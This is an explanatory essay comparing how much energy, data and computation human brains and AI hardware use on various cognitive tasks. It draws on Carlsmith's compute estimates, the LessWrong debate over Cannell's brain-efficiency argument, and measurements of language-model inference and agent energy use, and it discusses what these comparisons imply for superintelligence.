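# Cognitive tasks on which human brains may still be more efficient than electronic hardware, and what they imply for superintelligence

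## What does it mean to say a brain is more efficient than a computer?

Efficiency is how much of a result a system gets from a given amount of some resource. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single processor of the kind that runs large AI systems needs hundreds. These two numbers don't prove that brains are far more efficient than computers, though people often cite them as proof, because a watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and doesn't measure the work done in that second. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, makes the same objection and says that a fair comparison has to divide the power by the work.

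*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) treats a cognitive task, the work being compared here, as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. By this definition, a brain and a machine can do the same task even if they work in entirely different ways.

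Energy is only one of the resources a task consumes. Energy efficiency is how much of a task a system does, at a stated quality, per joule. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. One measure of sample efficiency is action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar interactive task, such as a video game without instructions. Time and money are also resources, and a system that uses less energy may still take longer or cost more. At 17 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy a brain uses in an hour would cost about a third of a cent, while an hour of the same person's labour costs thousands of times more.

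AI has reached efficiency parity on a task when it needs no more of a specified resource than a person does to achieve the same result. Robustness is a separate property that describes how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from those encountered during learning.

The brain's efficiency relative to a computer depends on the task, so the ratio on one task doesn't tell us the ratio on another. Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The brain, running at 20 watts, uses 600 joules in that time. A solar pocket calculator draws less than a thousandth of a watt and answers in under a second, so it uses less than a thousandth of a joule and is at least half a million times more energy-efficient. But the calculator cannot explain multiplication to a six-year-old, however much energy it uses.

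### The brain in figures

The brain processes information using neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels down a long fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The strength of a synapse changes with the activity of the cells on either side, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning to these changes.

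The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four only narrows the male average to between about 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and counted 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. The number of synapses is even less certain, between 10^14 and 10^15 (a hundred trillion to a quadrillion), so any total calculated from it is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that if each synapse stores about 4.7 bits, the brain's long-term memory holds between 59 and 590 terabytes. Of the 170 AI processors in the same review, the one with the most memory holds 0.288 terabytes.

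The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues reviewed brain-scanning studies and concluded that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during demanding, goal-directed tasks than at rest, which is a difference of roughly one watt.

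### How a language model is trained and run

Most current comparisons are between the brain and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is an artificial neural network, which performs a long sequence of multiplications and additions using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one simple calculation on two numbers. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are somewhat shorter than an average English word.

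Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Later stages train it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through trial and error.

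Inference is running the finished model on a task. The model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its parameters stay fixed, but it can still adapt to a new task using information in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Olin-Ammentorp points out that people, by contrast, take in new information and use it at once, with no separate training phase.

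Running a model takes less energy per user when many people use it at once. To produce a token, the processor has to fetch the parameters from memory, which for a model with 10 billion parameters of one byte each means moving 10 gigabytes. Operators can share that transfer among many users by processing their requests together, which is called batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as roughly (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy needed to load the parameters and m is the energy that each request adds. A token therefore takes m + k for a lone request and m + k/100 in a batch of a hundred. Batching also makes each user wait longer between tokens. A brain handles one conversation at a time, so it can't save energy this way, but it runs on 20 watts without doing so.

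### What a comparison counts

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that results per joule are meaningful only with an explicit accounting boundary, a statement of which energy flows count. In their extreme case, a device that receives blank memory from outside can in principle store information while giving off almost no heat. Its efficiency then looks unlimited, because the energy used to blank the memory falls outside the boundary and isn't counted.

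Published figures for AI have the same problem in a milder form. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 estimates of the energy AI systems use per task, excluding training and hardware manufacture. The 33 estimates for a short chatbot answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a hundredfold spread (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Much of the spread comes from differences in model size and method. Google, for instance, put its median text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours when it counted the whole server, idle machines and cooling, and at 0.10 when it counted only the active AI chips. Five estimates for comparable services agree within a factor of 1.8, and Bahi's reference value is 0.34 watt-hours. The unit of work matters even more. A task that a user delegates to a coding agent, which calls the model many times, uses about 440 times as much energy as a short answer, though that figure rests on a single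 analyst's estimate.

The boundary for human energy use can be drawn in at least four places. The table shows how long the 0.34 watt-hours used for one chatbot answer would keep a person going.

| What counts as the person's energy use | Power | Time that 0.34 watt-hours lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extra draw of hard thinking | 1 W | 20 minutes |
| The brain alone | 20 W | 1 minute |
| The whole body | 100 W | 12 seconds |
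| The full footprint: food supply, heating, transport, goods | about 2,000 W (rough world average) | 0.6 seconds |

Someone who takes two minutes to write the same answer uses less energy than the chatbot if only the extra watt counts, and more under every other accounting. There is a case for each boundary. Counting only the extra watt makes sense because the person would be alive anyway. Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's full 20 watts, because keeping the body stable and processing sights and sounds are not optional for a brain. The rest of the body can be included because a brain cannot run without a heart and lungs, much as a server cannot run without cooling. The full footprint shows how much energy a society uses to have a person available for work. No single person can do every job that people do, so only the population as a whole achieves human-level performance on all tasks. Even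 so, AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, proposes counting one person's labour for each task, and not the upkeep of the human race.

Training also takes a lot of computation. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition model that needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The energy used to train a model is a one-off total, while the brain's 20 watts is a running rate, so the two can't be compared directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reported that Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, complained about such comparisons in February 2026. Altman said that training a human takes about 20 years of life and food, on top of the evolution of everyone who came before. In his view, the fair test is the energy used per question once the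 model is trained, and by that test AI has "probably" caught up. OpenAI has an obvious interest in leaving training out, but the test is still sensible for anyone deciding whether to put a question to a person or to an existing model.

The comparison changes when training is included on both sides. A human body running at 100 watts uses about 22 million watt-hours in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Training larger models can take billions of watt-hours. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI does.

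The energy that training adds to each answer depends on how many answers the model gives. If a training run takes 10 billion watt-hours and the model gives a billion answers, about one day of ChatGPT's traffic at the end of 2024, training adds 10 watt-hours to each, about thirty times the energy of answering. Over a year at the same rate, it adds less than 0.03 watt-hours to each. A company can copy a trained model at will, but every new doctor has to go through medical school, so the energy of an upbringing is spread over only one person's work. Over a working life of 80,000 hours, the 22 million watt-hours of growing up add about 270 watts to the 100 watts the body uses at work.

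### Superintelligence and the two inferences

Capability is the level of performance a system can reach, regardless of the resources it uses, so a highly capable system can be very inefficient. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games, according to Carlsmith. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. By this count the program learned very inefficiently, but it plays better than any human. A capable program can also use energy inefficiently. If it beats the world champion while running on a 400-watt chip, it uses twenty times as much energy as the champion's brain during the game. When no person can produce the result at all, there is no human figure to compare with.

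In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition sets no limit on the energy or data the intellect uses. It is also more demanding than AI Impacts' definition of superhuman AI, which requires that systems together match people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some.

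Two inferences connect efficiency with superintelligence. One is common in informal debate, where people cite the brain's low power as a reason not to expect such machines soon. In full, it needs these steps:

1. On at least one cognitive task, a brain needs less energy, less data or fewer tries than any AI system does for the same result.
2. If that advantage lasts, it comes from something in brains that electronic hardware and current methods lack.
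3. A superintelligence would have to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, including those that depend on this task.
4. No machine can do that without whatever gives the brain its advantage.
5. Therefore the task marks a barrier to superintelligence.

The other inference starts from the opposite finding, that the brain has no such advantage left. It borrows its premises about physical possibility, machine advantages and incentives from the case AI Impacts makes for superhuman AI:

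1. There is no cognitive task on which a brain needs less of any resource than an AI system does.
2. If so, nothing special about brains protects any human ability from being overtaken.
3. Brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and we know of no reason to think that they are near the limits of possible intelligence.
4. Machines escape constraints that shaped the brain, such as the size of the skull and a tight food budget, and people can copy and edit them.
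5. More capable systems would be worth a great deal of money to whoever builds them, so people will keep trying.
6. Therefore gains on every front, up to superintelligence, are only a matter of time.

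## Does the brain compute more per joule than a chip?

Both inferences depend on whether the brain still needs less of some resource than a machine does, and the resource people cite most often is energy. We can first compare the hardware alone, by counting how many basic operations a brain and a chip each perform per joule. The basic operation is a multiplication or an addition on a chip, and usually a synaptic operation in a brain, which is one spike arriving at one synapse. Counting these operations is fairly easy, but it is hard to decide how many synaptic operations equal one multiplication or addition.

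### Synaptic operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp derives the brain's figure from three estimates: neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and it uses 20 watts. Counting each spike a synapse receives as one operation, the brain performs 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second, or 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule.

Most of the 170 AI processors in Olin-Ammentorp's review perform fewer operations per joule than even the lower figure. The ones that come close to it or exceed it tend to use numbers of only 4 or 8 bits (binary digits), which take much less energy to multiply than longer ones. Olin-Ammentorp expects that, if the trend continues, a digital multiplication will use no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade.

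By one way of counting, the chips of 2026 already match the brain's computation per joule. NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) run many of the largest AI models, is now mass-producing a GPU called Rubin. At its peak, Rubin performs 35 quadrillion FLOPs per second on 4-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers and 4 quadrillion on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's specifications list 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use. At that power, Rubin performs 14, 7 and 1.6 trillion FLOPs per joule, respectively. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives about 1.8 kilowatts for the GPU alone, which would raise these figures to roughly 19, 10 and 2 trillion. Real workloads fall short of these peaks, often because the processor is waiting for data.

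At 8 bits, then, a Rubin data centre's figure is twice the brain's lower estimate and a fifth of the upper one. The comparison depends on how operations are counted. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOPs. If a synaptic operation corresponds to the pair, Rubin's figure halves to 3.5 trillion, the same as the brain's lower estimate. The comparison also depends on how often neurons fire. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, allows only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. If that rate held for the whole brain, the brain's range would drop to between 0.8 and 8 trillion. With 8-bit numbers, the brain and the chip are within about a factor of ten of each other, and either could be more efficient depending on these assumptions.

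### What a spike is worth

There are good reasons to count a spike as less than one multiplication. Carlsmith points out that a spike is all-or-nothing, so its basic effect is to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes an addition but no multiplication. An artificial neuron passes on a graded number, and a biological neuron may need several spikes to convey the same information through its firing rate. Many spikes have no effect, because a synapse releases its chemicals only some of the time, with a probability from under 10% to over 90%. Synapse strengths also have low precision. Olin-Ammentorp estimates 4.7 bits per synapse, and some of the estimates Carlsmith collects are as low as one bit or less.

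There are equally good reasons to count it as much more. When a spike arrives, channels in the receiving cell's membrane open and then close over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, allows 40 FLOPs to reproduce this response. The synapse also adjusts its own strength as it is used, whereas a chip needs separate calculations to change a parameter. Dendrites, the branches that carry the synapses, do some processing too, so the combined effect of several spikes can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

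One experiment gives an idea of how much this could add. In a 2020 study that Carlsmith describes, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict when a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron would fire. The network had seven layers with 128 channels each, and it predicted the spikes accurately to the millisecond. Carlsmith estimates that running this and similar models takes between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOPs per second for each cell. A neuron receives about 4,200 spikes a second by Olin-Ammentorp's figures, so that is thousands to millions of FLOPs per spike received.

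But the arithmetic needed to imitate a device is a poor measure of the work the device does. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more arithmetic than the calculator itself performs. Similarly, the arithmetic needed to model a neuron is an upper limit on how much computation the neuron contributes to thinking, and the true amount may be far lower.

### Carlsmith's estimate

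Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough for a machine to perform any task that a human brain can, given the right software. His main method starts from 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second.

Working out when each neuron fires could take about as much computation. A very simple neuron model takes around 10^4 FLOPs per second, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes around 10^6. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOPs per second. A rough check is to estimate how much computation would do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and scale it up to a whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 and got 10^14 calculations per second, though Carlsmith gives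 this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPs per second is enough, and sees an under 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOPs per second on 20 watts, it performs 50 trillion per joule, about seven times as many as a Rubin data centre does with 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough to represent what happens at a synapse. The table repeats the calculation for the rest of his range.

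| Computation that would match a brain | Power a Rubin data centre would use for it | Compared with the brain's 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOPs per second (low end of the plausible range) | 1.4 W | 14 times less |
| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 140 W | 7 times more |
| 10^17 (high end of the plausible range) | 14 kW | 700 times more |
| 10^21 (under 10% chance that more is needed) | 140 MW | 7 million times more |

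So the chip is more efficient at one end of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, and the brain is hundreds of times more efficient at the other. The range is wide because neuroscientists still know little about how brains process information. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide variety of situations.

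The table also presents amounts of computation that would be enough to match the brain as if they were necessary. Carlsmith compares his method to studying an old steel bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough to build one that does the same job. A cleverer design might need far fewer. Similarly, a machine that doesn't copy the brain's way of performing a task might need much less computation than any row of the table shows.

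### Landauer's limit and the Cannell dispute

Erasing a bit, a basic step in computing, takes a minimum amount of energy known as Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has one fixed value after erasure, so the computer has fewer possible states. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings can't decrease, so the surroundings have to absorb some heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules.

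Brains and chips both use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. The brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, so each one uses between 10 million and 100 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An 8-bit FLOP in a Rubin data centre uses about 50 million times that minimum. Both operations are much more complex than erasing a bit, so the real inefficiency is smaller. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in a 1998 paper, cited by Carlsmith, that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

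Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, thinks this gap is mostly an illusion. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a computer of its size. If so, future hardware would have little room to improve on it, and Cannell uses this to argue against a sudden AI takeover.

The argument adds three energy requirements to Landauer's minimum. The first is for reliability. A bit held with the minimum energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, is wrong about half the time because of heat noise, and making errors rare takes about 1 electronvolt, or fifty times as much. The second is for wiring. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses this energy again to pass a bit along, and estimates that all the brain's wiring needs roughly 1 watt. The third is for the synapses,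 which represent numbers by amounts of electric charge. For 8-bit precision, a synapse needs about 100,000 charged particles per operation, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. The total of one or two watts is about a tenth of what the brain uses.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, argues that the laws of physics don't require any of this energy use. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and only the Landauer minimum has to end up as heat, however reliable the bit is. Moving a bit doesn't require erasing it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine also doesn't have to multiply the way a synapse does, with charged particles. By the reply's calculation, the physical minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less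 than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method gives about 6,000.

Cannell answered that he was discussing only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. Brains and today's chips both work this way. Reversible computers, which recover the energy, may never be practical at room temperature, and Cannell said almost nobody was working on them. He also accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently.

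In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong user offered money to anyone who would check the argument, which he found important but couldn't judge. The contest drew more than a hundred comments, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced four winners of $150 each, with Cannell paying part of the money. The organiser, a self-described layman, picked the winners for bringing new and substantial technical arguments. No panel of experts ruled on who was right, so the awards are weak evidence against Cannell. However, the organiser, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, ended up much more sceptical of it. He called the tile model "likely invalid" but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

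On their merits, two of the winning arguments seriously weaken the wiring estimate. Steven Byrnes pointed out that when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire almost at once, so there is no row of tiles copying a bit from one to the next. A commenter called spxtr used the manufacturer's figures to work out the heat loss in a 100-metre coaxial cable. Given a 1-watt signal, the cable can carry up to about 160 billion bits per second and loses 0.9 watts as heat. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as a lower bound.

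Cables like that wouldn't fit inside a chip, where wires usually lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. But a coaxial cable is a conventional wire, so the example also counts against Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers. It suggests that the losses in chips come from engineering constraints, which may or may not be surmountable, rather than from a physical minimum. Cannell's claim that the brain is close to the practical limit could still be true, but the physics doesn't establish it. Nor does a limit on future hardware settle whether the brain is more efficient than today's chips. Cannell estimated that the brain used about 30 times less energy than a 2021 GPU for a similar amount of computation.

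### Memory and the cost of moving data

The brain's clearest hardware advantage is that it stores memory where it computes. A synapse stores its strength in its physical structure and applies it there when a spike arrives, whereas a chip has to fetch each parameter from memory.

Chip designers would like to keep every parameter next to the arithmetic circuits, but SRAM, the memory used there, takes up a lot of space because each bit needs six transistors. Olin-Ammentorp notes that recent manufacturing advances have barely shrunk them. NVIDIA's H100, an earlier GPU, has 80 gigabytes of slower, denser memory beside the processor, but only 50 megabytes in its shared on-chip store and 34 megabytes in the small stores closest to the circuits. Almost all of a large model therefore sits in the slower memory, and its parameters stream through the processor as the model runs.

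Cannell calculates that reading a brain-scale 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes, from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules. A machine that did this a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts before doing any arithmetic. The calculation uses a typical energy loss for chip wires, at the upper end of the range spxtr gives, so it doesn't depend on the disputed tile model. The brain avoids these transfers, without any batching, by using its synapses in place and sending only spikes over long distances. It has much less to send because it has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses.

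Memory capacity is also a problem. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the 59 to 590 terabytes that Olin-Ammentorp attributes to the brain would take about 200 to 2,000 of them. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts. This gap is much larger than the one in operations per joule, but it matters only if a machine needs as much memory as a brain. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters takes up half a terabyte, less than a hundredth of the lower estimate for the brain.

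Engineers can move memory closer to the arithmetic, but they lose capacity. The Groq 3, a chip that NVIDIA announced in 2026 for producing text quickly, holds about 500 megabytes of on-chip SRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). It can read that memory at about 80 terabytes per second, roughly four times as fast as a Rubin GPU reads its own. But a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need 2,000 Groq chips to hold it, compared with four Rubin GPUs.

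The brain's design also involves tradeoffs. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run about a billion cycles a second. Cannell calculates that a brain-like device running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. A synapse's strength also can't be moved elsewhere, whereas a chip's parameters are digital, so a company can copy them exactly and send them anywhere.

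### Neuromorphic chips and living neurons

Neuromorphic engineers build hardware that borrows features of the brain, such as keeping memory beside the circuits that use it, or sending signals only when something changes. The first approach has produced the best results so far. In 2023, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM described NorthPole, a chip that keeps all its memory among its computing cores. On a standard image-recognition test, it processed about 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU built with a comparable manufacturing process. But NorthPole holds only 224 megabytes, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. In 2024, IBM needed 16 NorthPole cards to run a language model with 3 billion parameters.

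Intel has tried to copy more of the brain's design. Its Hala Point system, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons that communicate in spikes, and it draws up to 2,600 watts. It has about 1/75 as many neurons as a human brain and uses up to 130 times the power. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks. That is about twice the peak figure for a whole Rubin data centre, although Intel's figure comes from a research machine and the two figures don't count energy use in the same way. Neither project has shown that neuromorphic hardware can run models as capable as today's leading ones on less energy.

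Learning may be harder to copy than storage. Olin-Ammentorp argues that the brain changes only the synapses involved in an experience, while standard training calculates an adjustment for every parameter in the network. Researchers have tried many alternatives, but Olin-Ammentorp judges that none yet lets a large language model determine which of its parameters to update and still learn well.

A few groups have tried computing with living neurons. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed. Within five minutes, the cultures were sustaining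 longer rallies than the controls, but they still played poorly, and a very simple program could easily have beaten them. At the brain's average power per neuron, the cells would use about 0.2 milliwatts. The incubator and electronics around them use thousands of times more, so the culture is efficient only if the comparison excludes the equipment that keeps it alive and connects it to the game.

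## Which tasks does a brain do with less energy than an AI system?

The brain's energy use per basic operation is within about a factor of ten of that of the best chips of 2026. But this is a poor guide to the energy each uses on a task, because the number of operations can range from a handful to quadrillions, and a brain and a machine rarely do a task the same way. Unless otherwise noted, the comparisons here count the brain's 20 watts for a person and the electricity the processors use while running for an AI system. The energy used for training is discussed at the end.

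### Arithmetic

Machines have their largest energy advantage over people in arithmetic, as the example of the pocket calculator showed. The advantage is smaller for a language model, which uses about 13 joules to work through the same multiplication in 50 tokens, based on the measurements of conversational models below. That is far less than the person's 600 joules, but more than ten thousand times as much as the calculator uses.

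AI systems also use less energy than brains to do simple sorting of text. According to Bahi, a small language model needs about 0.0023 watt-hours to assign a short text to a category, such as labelling a review favourable or unfavourable. A brain uses that much energy, about 8 joules, in 0.4 seconds, and few people can read a review that fast.

### Ordinary text

People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA GPUs, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word.

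In more recent measurements, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy use of 46 AI models on NVIDIA's H100 and its successor, the B200. In ordinary conversation, the language models on the B200 averaged 184 joules and 717 tokens per response, or about 0.26 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is about half a joule per word, a twelfth of the brain's figure. Plain English usually takes fewer than two tokens per word, so the real gap is probably larger.

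These figures cover only the GPUs. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites data from Google's services, where the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling bring total energy use to about 1.7 times that of the active chips. With that factor, the models use about 0.9 joules per word, and the brain still uses nearly seven times as much.

The brain also uses much less energy per word in speech than in writing, because writing is much slower. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) assumes a writing speed of 300 words an hour, a rate taken from a magazine article about Mark Twain's output. At that speed a brain uses 240 joules per word. The brain uses less energy than the models only in speech, and only if we count just the extra watt it draws when thinking hard. Counted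 that way, a speaker would use 0.3 joules per word and a writer 12.

### A model with only one user

The models reach these figures through batching. If we divide it through by b, the number of requests in a batch, Olin-Ammentorp's formula for the energy per token becomes

E(b) = m + k/b

so a lone user pays for all of k, the energy of loading the parameters, while in a large batch the energy per token approaches m, the energy that each request adds.

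Yang and Armour measured both ends of this curve by running seven model configurations on a server with eight H100s, with either as many requests as it could handle or one at a time. Serving one request at a time took 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5. If the energy per token in a full batch is 1, then m is close to 1 and k is about 5.6, so roughly 85% of a lone user's energy goes to work that a full batch would share. With one request at a time, the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly, but its power fell only by a factor of 1.5 because GPUs keep drawing power while they wait for data.

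With one user, the seven configurations needed between 9.8 and 33 joules per token, or about 20 to 66 joules per word. A person talking at normal speed uses 3 to 11 times less energy per word, but a person writing 300 words an hour still uses more. An eight-GPU server is more hardware than one person needs, and a small model on a desktop computer would probably use less energy per word, though it would be less capable.

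The formula treats m as fixed, but m grows with the length of the input because the processor has to read each user's text separately. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, compared batches of 16 requests with single requests, for answers of ten tokens. Batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 when the input was 512 tokens long, but only by a factor of 1.17 when it was about 4,000 tokens long.

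Published figures also differ partly because they make different assumptions about how busy the hardware is. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026) estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large, well-run services, and concludes that prominent estimates based on less realistic conditions are 4 to 20 times too high.

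### Hard problems

Harder questions take more energy because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chung and colleagues gave models graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, and the models wrote 6,988 tokens on average, ten times as many as in conversation. Each token also took about two and a half times as much energy, because a model stores data for every token so far, so long answers fill the GPU's memory and the GPU can process fewer requests at once. Each response took 4,625 joules on average, 25 times as much as in conversation.

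A 20-watt brain uses 4,625 joules in 3 minutes and 51 seconds, so a person who solves the problem faster than that uses less energy than the average model did. An expert might manage that on a question from their own field, but someone from another field could spend hours on it and still get it wrong.

The average covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. It doesn't cover the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers ran each model on B200 GPUs in its most economical setting and counted only GPU energy, without cooling or idle machines. They also averaged over all responses, right or wrong. To correct for these omissions, let f be the total energy divided by the GPU energy, and p the share of responses that are correct. The break-even time in seconds is then

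t = 4,625 × f / (20 × p)

If f is 1.7, Google's factor, and p is, say, 0.8, the person has about eight minutes. The person's wrong answers shorten this time, just as the model's lengthen it.

Competition mathematics allows a closer comparison, because Yang and Armour divided the energy by the number of correct answers. They tested 86 open-weight models on tasks that included problems from the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students. Among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80% of the problems, GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 watt-hours for GPT-OSS-120B on a single workstation GPU to 50 watt-hours for GLM-4.7 on eight H100s. Human contestants get three hours for 15 problems, and a brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A contestant with a perfect score therefore uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and one who solves five problems uses 12. Both contestants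 use more energy per correct answer than the most efficient configuration and less than the least efficient one.

The choice of model can determine whether the brain or the machine uses less energy. Across seven tests, Yang and Armour found that turning on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 and raised its score by a median of 4.5 points, though 8 of 44 configurations scored worse with it. In the most extreme case, one configuration used 27 times as much energy as another that scored at least as well.

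### Hours of professional work

For longer jobs, AI systems work as agents, in which a program calls the model repeatedly and may open a file, run a command or check a result between calls. On each call, the model processes much of the earlier text again, so the energy used depends on all the text it processes, most of which the user never sees. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured energy use on software tasks and found that it generally rises with the complexity of the agent.

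*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy AI agents used on 220 tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments from 44 occupations. One accounting task is to work out the profit and loss of a concert tour. Five open-weight models did each task, and another AI model judged whether the result was at least as good as an expert's. The agents used between 27 and 143 watt-hours per task on average, including GPUs, other processors, memory and failed runs, but not cooling.

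A brain uses the same amount of energy in roughly one to seven hours. But comparing whole tasks would make the agents look too efficient, because some of their results were worse than the expert's. A better measure is the energy used per hour of expert time saved, which counts the energy of every run but only the time saved by successful ones. GLM 5.2, which produced the most valuable work, needed about 73 watt-hours per hour saved. Gemma 4 31B saved about a third less time but needed only 26 watt-hours per hour saved. The expert's brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour, so it is more efficient than both models, though only slightly more efficient than Gemma.

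The expert also needs a computer. Zeinali and colleagues assume that a laptop in active use draws 30 watts, which raises the person's total to 50 watts. With the laptop included, Gemma uses less energy than the expert, while GLM uses more. If we also count the expert's whole body, both models use less.

These margins are too narrow to support firm conclusions, especially since the AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 results. Energy use also depends heavily on hardware. Qwen3.6-27B, another of the models, used 3.24 times as much energy on eight H100s as on one, and finished only 22% sooner. GLM saved 65% less time per joule when compared with experts who already use AI, using about 210 watt-hours for each hour saved.

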